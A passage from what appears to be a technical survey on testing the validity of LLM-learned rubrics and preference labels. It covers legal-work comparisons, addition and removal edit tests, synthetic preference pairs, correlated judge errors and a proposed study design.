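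This comparison favours the classifier. It worked from the difference between each damaged rubric and its clean original, while the language model saw only one rubric and also had to consider that nothing was wrong. A developer with a newly learned rubric has no clean original to compare it with. The study does show that different failures produce different patterns in the measurements, and that some measurements can easily be misleading. Merging several criteria into one made the rubrics worse but raised their average relevance score, because a merged criterion touches on more of the task. A system that learned criteria by maximizing relevance would probably come to favour merged ones.

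For the ninth failure, Aich and colleagues correlated each criterion's weight in the original expert rubrics with its content validity ratio, to see whether the experts had given more points to the more essential criteria. In 12 of the 60 rubrics, every criterion had the same ratio, so the correlation couldn't be calculated. Among the other 48, the average correlation was only 0.195, and in ten it was negative, meaning those rubrics tended to give more points to less essential criteria.

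However, the "panel" was GPT-5.5 playing five personas, including a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task about emergency heart care. The Cambridge test experiments showed that asking one model to play several people adds little variety. The finding is therefore that some experts' weights conflict with GPT-5.5's judgment of what is essential, and in some of those cases the experts may be right. A correlation over a short list of criteria is also noisy, so a few of the ten could be due to chance. A negative value is a good reason to have a person recheck the weights.

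### Rubrics against preferences in legal work

*JudgmentBench* compares expert rubrics with preferences directly. In the study, 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience assessed outputs for 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs, following instructions to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision and four other respects. For each task, a lawyer either scored three outputs with an expert rubric or compared them in pairs.

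| | Rubrics | Preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, all lawyers combined | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Individual comparisons that favoured the better level | 54.2% | 66.9% |

The first row exaggerates the difference, because combining many judgments cancels random error and turns a modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. The second row is closer to how informative one lawyer's assessment is.

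The rubrics' main problem was that most of their criteria didn't separate the outputs. When the researchers compared two quality levels on a single criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Criteria that produce ties can still be valid. For example, a memo on a merger agreement may have to identify the termination clause. If every output does, the criterion doesn't discriminate between them, but it still describes part of a good memo. Item analysis would remove it, and the rubric would then not penalize a later model for omitting the clause.

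The preferences also depended a good deal on length, since the better outputs tended to be longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse the length difference and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. Removing that share would reduce the advantage from 16.9 points to about 6, for an accuracy of roughly 56%, which is close to the rubrics' 54.2%. Nobody corrected the rubric scores for length, so they may partly reflect length too. Some of the length effect may also reflect real quality.

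The experiment doesn't show which method is more valid, partly because the "intended order" was only an instruction to a model. The researchers note that rubrics and preferences are each a definition of quality, so neither is a neutral standard for judging the other.

### Evidence without a clean standard

Psychologists have the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, which also have no master measurement. They usually work out what else should be true if a test measures the intended trait, then check as many of those predictions as possible. Aich and colleagues trace this approach to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. Scores on the criterion about the tilt of the Earth's axis, for example, should rise when experts find fewer scientific errors, stay the same when someone pads the answer, and better predict the choices of annotators who know some astronomy than the choices of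 those who don't.

A successful prediction is weaker evidence of quality when the criteria and the preferences share a fault. If users prefer long answers and experts write rubrics that reward completeness, a length criterion will agree with both, even if longer answers are no better. Agreement with users' preferences is stronger evidence when the criteria were written without access to any responses, as in RubricBench. A good result is very weak evidence when the criteria, labels and judge all come from one model.

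Evaluators should also check that a criterion doesn't measure something else. Suppose a judge and a group of experts both rate 200 explanations for accuracy and for depth. The judge's accuracy ratings correlate at 0.3 with the experts' accuracy ratings and at 0.8 with its own depth ratings. The judge's accuracy ratings then mostly reflect its general impression, however well they predict labels. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed this kind of comparison in 1959, and it needs only a second criterion and a second source of ratings. Aich and colleagues use a related check, mixing a rubric's criteria with impostors, such as generic statements about quality or criteria from a neighbouring field. If the impostors score as high as the real criteria on some measurement, that measurement can't be evidence that the real criteria are valid.

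When the sources disagree, examining the disagreement is often more useful than averaging them, because each source's faults are partly known. If annotators reward a criterion that experts reject, and the effect disappears among responses of similar length, the labels probably reflect length rather than quality. If experts insist on a criterion that never affects anyone's choice, the criterion may be pedantic, or it may concern something annotators can't easily see, such as whether a legal citation is real. A developer who keeps only the criteria that predict preferences will discard both kinds, and can tell them apart only by checking the citations themselves.

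## Can criteria be tested without relying on preference labels?

Most of the methods described so far start with a preference label and look for criteria that fit it. Some newer methods choose a criterion first, then write or select responses that differ on it, and check whether the difference affects quality.

In the seasons example, one label couldn't show whether "keeps to a single short paragraph" was a good reason to prefer Answer A. A developer could test this by taking a good one-paragraph explanation, spreading the same content over three paragraphs, and asking which version is better for a ten-year-old. This test has no label to rationalize, but someone or something still has to decide which version is better, and in most of these methods a language model does.

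### Adding and removing one feature

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, build a rubric for one prompt from scratch. A model proposes a criterion, which then has to pass two tests:

- **Removal test.** A model writes an answer that passes the new criterion and all the existing ones. It then makes the smallest edit that causes the answer to fail the new criterion.
- **Addition test.** A model writes the best answer it can that fails the new criterion but passes the others. It then makes the smallest edit that causes the answer to pass.

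A judge that sees the task but not the rubric compares the two versions in each test. The method keeps the criterion only if the passing version wins both times.

The removal test alone can pass criteria that it shouldn't. Yang and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about which number is prime, whose answer is 29. The proposed criterion is that the response checks the options in at least two steps. Editing a two-step answer to fail this criterion removes all the reasoning and leaves only "Answer: (C)". The judge prefers the original because it gives a justification, not because it has two steps. The addition test starts from a good one-step answer, that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this into two steps doesn't improve it, so the judge declares a tie and the method rejects the criterion.

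Yang and colleagues also calculate how much a criterion could improve a model. They assume that training makes every response satisfy the rubric and otherwise changes the model as little as possible. Suppose a share *p* of the responses that pass the current rubric already pass the new criterion, and these are on average Δ points better than those that fail it. Adding the criterion then raises average quality by

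(1 − *p*)Δ

If Δ is 2 points, the gain is 1.6 points when 20% of responses already pass and only 0.2 when 90% do.

In one of their experiments, a model added one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 rubrics from each of three benchmarks. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric, either by reading both rubrics or by comparing responses written to satisfy them. Reading the rubrics was 15% to 72% accurate, and worse than guessing in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Comparing responses was 65% to 91% accurate. So a model that judges a harmful criterion by its wording will often mistake it for an improvement.

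The finished rubrics were tested on nine sets of preference pairs, whose labels were used only for scoring. They were the most accurate on seven of the nine. The average accuracies show what each part contributed:

| How the rubric was made | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Written once from the prompt | 71.07% |
| Repeated proposals, chosen by reading the rubrics | 74.28% |
| Repeated proposals, removal test only | 76.11% |
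| Repeated proposals, addition test only | 77.25% |
| Repeated proposals, both tests | 79.24% |

The strongest rival method scored 76.01%. The addition test also made the rubrics less sensitive to style when the rejected response was longer or had more formatting, though accuracy still generally fell on those pairs. The comparison shows that these rubrics are better than others, but it doesn't include a judge with no rubric, so we can't tell how much they improve on using none.

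### A fixed panel of responses

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests all the candidate criteria on the same six responses to each prompt, because writing new responses for every criterion takes a lot of compute. Qwen3-30B writes two strong responses, Llama-3.1-70B two medium ones and Mistral-7B two weak ones. The instructions to the models reinforce these differences in quality, for example by asking for a minor factual error in one of the weak responses.

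Two judges apply each criterion to all six responses. The method favours criteria whose scores vary across responses and on which the judges agree. It penalizes criteria that rank the responses the same way as other criteria do. A separate check of the wording tests whether each criterion is clear and relevant to the task.

The wording check was essential. When Qian and colleagues selected criteria using the panel alone, 17.84% of the criteria they chose failed the check. Using both the panel and the wording check gave the best accuracy on 750 preference pairs, but only 49.9%, compared with 48.1% for criteria with no selection. This small gain could be due to chance, and all the scores were close to what guessing would achieve.

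The discrimination formula uses the variance of a criterion's scores and ignores which responses scored high. If a criterion gives strong responses 0.9, medium ones 0.5 and weak ones 0.1, the variance is 0.107. A criterion that gives the weak responses 0.9 and the strong ones 0.1 has the same variance. The intended quality levels guarantee some variety in the panel, but only the wording check can catch a criterion that works backwards. Correlating the scores with the intended levels would be an easy improvement.

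Qian and colleagues checked the levels by having two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate the responses. The average ratings fell from strong to medium to weak, as intended. However, no people checked the levels, and an average can hide individual panels where the order was wrong. Quality is also tied to the model that wrote the response, so a criterion that rewards a feature typical of Qwen's responses would separate strong responses from weak ones. One of the two judges is also a Qwen model.

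The same paper gives a reason for caution about controlled edits. The researchers took responses that satisfied every expert criterion and edited each one to fail exactly one criterion. Judges then had to identify the failed criterion without flagging any others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so for 26.8% of the responses and Llama-3.1-405B for 33.9%. This is a strict standard, since a judge that is right 90% of the time on each of ten criteria would get all ten right only 35% of the time if its errors were independent. But *Rubrics on Trial* relies on a model to confirm that each edit affected only the intended criterion, and these results suggest that the model will often be wrong.

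### Making preference pairs from criteria

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, use criteria to create preference data for training. The method works like this:

1. A model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and several models produce a total of 20 responses to each prompt.
2. A judge scores each response out of ten on the criterion. In a separate call, without seeing the criterion, it scores overall quality.
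3. An activation test compares the overall scores of responses that pass the criterion with those that fail.
4. An attribution ratio selects pairs that differ mainly on the criterion.

The activation test uses Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average overall quality scores of passing and failing responses, divided by their pooled standard deviation. If the averages are 7.8 and 7.0 and the standard deviation is 1.0, *d* is 0.8. The method keeps prompts with a *d* between 0.5 and 2.0, to exclude criteria that make no difference and those that make a trivially obvious one.

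The attribution ratio for a pair is

Δ<sub>A</sub> / max(Δ<sub>A</sub>, Δ<sub>B</sub>)

where Δ<sub>A</sub> is the gap on the criterion and Δ<sub>B</sub> is the gap in overall quality. In one medical example, the responses scored 9 and 1 on the criterion and 8 and 6 overall, so the ratio is 8/8, or 1. A pair with gaps of 2 and 5 has a ratio of 0.4, below the minimum of 0.6.

Neither check shows that the criterion caused the difference in quality. If stronger models cite more sources and also reason better, citing sources will pass the activation test even if it adds nothing to quality. The attribution ratio compares only the sizes of the gaps. A response that is four points better on citations and two points better overall gets a ratio of 1, even if the judge added those two points for length.

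The resulting data were still useful for training. From 2,019 provisions of Chinese law, the method produced 6,158 pairs, and training on them raised Qwen3-8B's score on a legal benchmark from 41.3 to 47.9, compared with 44.9 after training on about 35,000 human-labelled HelpSteer3 pairs. Training on random pairs from the same pool of responses lowered the score to 33.4, so the selection mattered, though each result comes from a single training run.

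The legal experiment is also the best example of avoiding preference labels, since its criteria came from statutes. In the general-purpose experiment, 20,000 synthetic pairs beat the HelpSteer3 pairs on every reported benchmark. But *Auto-Rubric* had extracted the criteria from HelpSteer3, so any taste its annotators shared could have entered through them.

### Causal and spurious attributes

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, train a reward model to respond to causal features of an answer rather than spurious ones. They call a feature causal if it makes an answer better, as accuracy does, and spurious if it only tends to accompany better answers, as length may. A language model lists the causal attributes for a question and rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of them. The intended direction of the edit provides the label.

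Such edits rarely change only one thing. Making an explanation clearer may also make it longer, so a reward model could learn to reward length. Paraphrasing an answer to change only its style has the opposite problem, because it can accidentally change the content. Srivastava and colleagues mainly use a cleverer approach that doesn't edit the spurious features. They put the same two answers under an unrelated question and label them as a tie. Under a question about tax returns, both explanations of the seasons are useless, so any preference between them must come from something irrelevant. If *s* is the difference between the two scores, the penalty for a tied pair is

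−½[log σ(*s*) + log σ(−*s*)]

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

In one set of tests, this training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8%. The model also did better than rival methods on 21 of 23 kinds of change that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing. But it did worse than an earlier method in three of six comparisons on RewardBench's hard chat questions.

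The method still relies on preference labels, because it adds these pairs to an existing preference dataset. But swapping in the unrelated question could be an easy way to test a learned criterion. If a judge still passes the long answer about the seasons as "thorough" when the question is about tax returns, the criterion is probably measuring length.

### Are these tests independent?

Avoiding preference labels removes one source of error, but the models' own idea of quality takes its place. The same model, or closely related ones, often fill several roles:

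| Method | Source of the criteria | Writer of the responses | Judge during selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Rubrics on Trial* | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| *From Structure to Validity* | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen, Llama and Mistral models | Qwen and Llama models |
| *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* | Statutes or existing rubrics and labels | Several models | DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without the criterion |
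| *Causal Rubrics* | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash edits existing answers | None; the intended edit sets the label |

Suppose a model treats several examples as necessary for a good explanation. It proposes the criterion "gives at least three examples", writes an answer with three, and removes two for the removal test. As the judge, it prefers the original, and in the addition test it prefers the version with extra examples. The criterion passes both tests even if one example would have been better for a child. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that a check can't find a contradiction when models share an internally consistent error.

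In *Rubrics on Trial*, the same model writes both versions in a pair, so a judge can't simply favour its own work over another model's. But this bias can return in later stages. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge can give inflated scores to a model trained on data from a related model. In the training experiments of Yang and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini provided the rewards and GPT-4.1 judged most of the results, so some of the measured improvement could reflect preferences the two models share.

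Using judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured how often judges make mistakes on the same preference pairs. The formula that discounts a set of criteria for overlap also discounts a panel of judges for correlated errors. Ten judgments from five small models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of 0.07, so a mixed panel provides more independent evidence. It doesn't necessarily make better decisions, since the majority vote of the three leading models was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared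 with 91.5% for a mixed panel of 11.

Other studies support this concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models, and models from the same developer, had more strongly correlated errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of that gap may reflect noise in the labels rather than shared mistakes.

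The best remedy is evidence from outside the models, such as a program's output, a statute or experts' blind comparisons. Experts could judge only a random sample of the edited pairs, and the developer could check how often the model agreed with them.

### A study design

The design below is this reference's own synthesis, and no published study appears to have carried out all of it. The numbers are illustrative.

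Researchers collect 6,000 preference pairs for one kind of task, such as explanations for general readers, so that each criterion can apply to many prompts. They use 2,000 pairs to write criteria, 2,000 to select them and 2,000 to test them, with no prompt in more than one set. As with cross-validation, this prevents criteria from scoring well just because they fit the pairs used to write them. With 2,000 test pairs, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 65% is about plus or minus two percentage points. The researchers also decide in advance how they will select criteria.

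They then add five arms:

1. **Reversed labels.** The researchers run the label reversal test on the writing pairs, and experts who don't know the label rate whether each criterion is sensible.
2. **Shuffled labels.** The researchers replace the labels in the writing and selection sets with coin flips, then repeat the whole procedure. The test labels stay the same.
3. **Repeated labels.** Three new annotators label 500 of the writing pairs, to find labels that are probably wrong.
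4. **No criteria.** The same judge decides the test pairs with no criteria, with irrelevant criteria and with the learned ones.
5. **Controlled edits.** For each of 20 selected criteria, the researchers create 50 pairs, half by removing the feature and half by adding it. Experts who don't know the criterion choose the better version.

The two hypotheses predict different results:

| Arm | If the criteria track quality | If the criteria rationalize labels |
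| --- | --- | --- |
| Original labels | Criteria predict the labels of test pairs well above chance | Accuracy on test pairs is close to 50% |
| Reversed labels | The writer produces far fewer sensible, effective criteria for reversed labels | It produces about as many for either label |
| Shuffled labels | Many more criteria survive selection with real labels than with shuffled ones | About as many survive with either |
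| Repeated labels | Criteria for labels that are probably wrong often fail the consistency filter | They pass about as often as criteria for other labels |
| No criteria | Learned criteria make the judge more accurate than no criteria or irrelevant ones | Learned criteria bring no improvement |
| Controlled edits | Experts prefer the passing version in both kinds of edit | Experts have no consistent preference, or prefer the failing version |

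The baseline for the reversed-label results should account for errors in the original labels. If 20% of the original labels are wrong, reversing every label makes those 20% correct. A writer that could justify only correct labels would therefore succeed on 80% of the original labels and 20% of the reversed ones. There may also be honest reasons to prefer either of two responses that are about equally good, so the researchers should report results for clear and close pairs separately.

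At the same error rate, if annotators err independently, all three new annotators will contradict the original label on about 54 of the 500 pairs, and the original will be wrong on about 51 of those. That is enough to distinguish a filter that passes 90% of wrong labels from one that passes 50%.

The judge in the no-criteria arm should be unrelated to the models that wrote the responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, seven of eight judges favoured their own answers even without criteria. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no such bias with its detailed rubrics, but it tested only one model from each of two families.

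The arms could also give mixed results, because the arms with reversed and repeated labels test the writer, while the others mainly test the criteria left after selection. A writer might invent a reason for almost any label, but selection on thousands of pairs might still leave a good set of criteria.

A preference that annotators share, such as for long answers, would be harder to detect, because a criterion that rewards it could also do well in the shuffled-label and no-criteria arms. The controlled edits could expose it if the experts don't share it. The researchers should therefore include pairs that differ only in padding and screen the criteria for DIF by length. At five minutes per comparison, the 1,000 edited pairs would take one expert about 83 hours.
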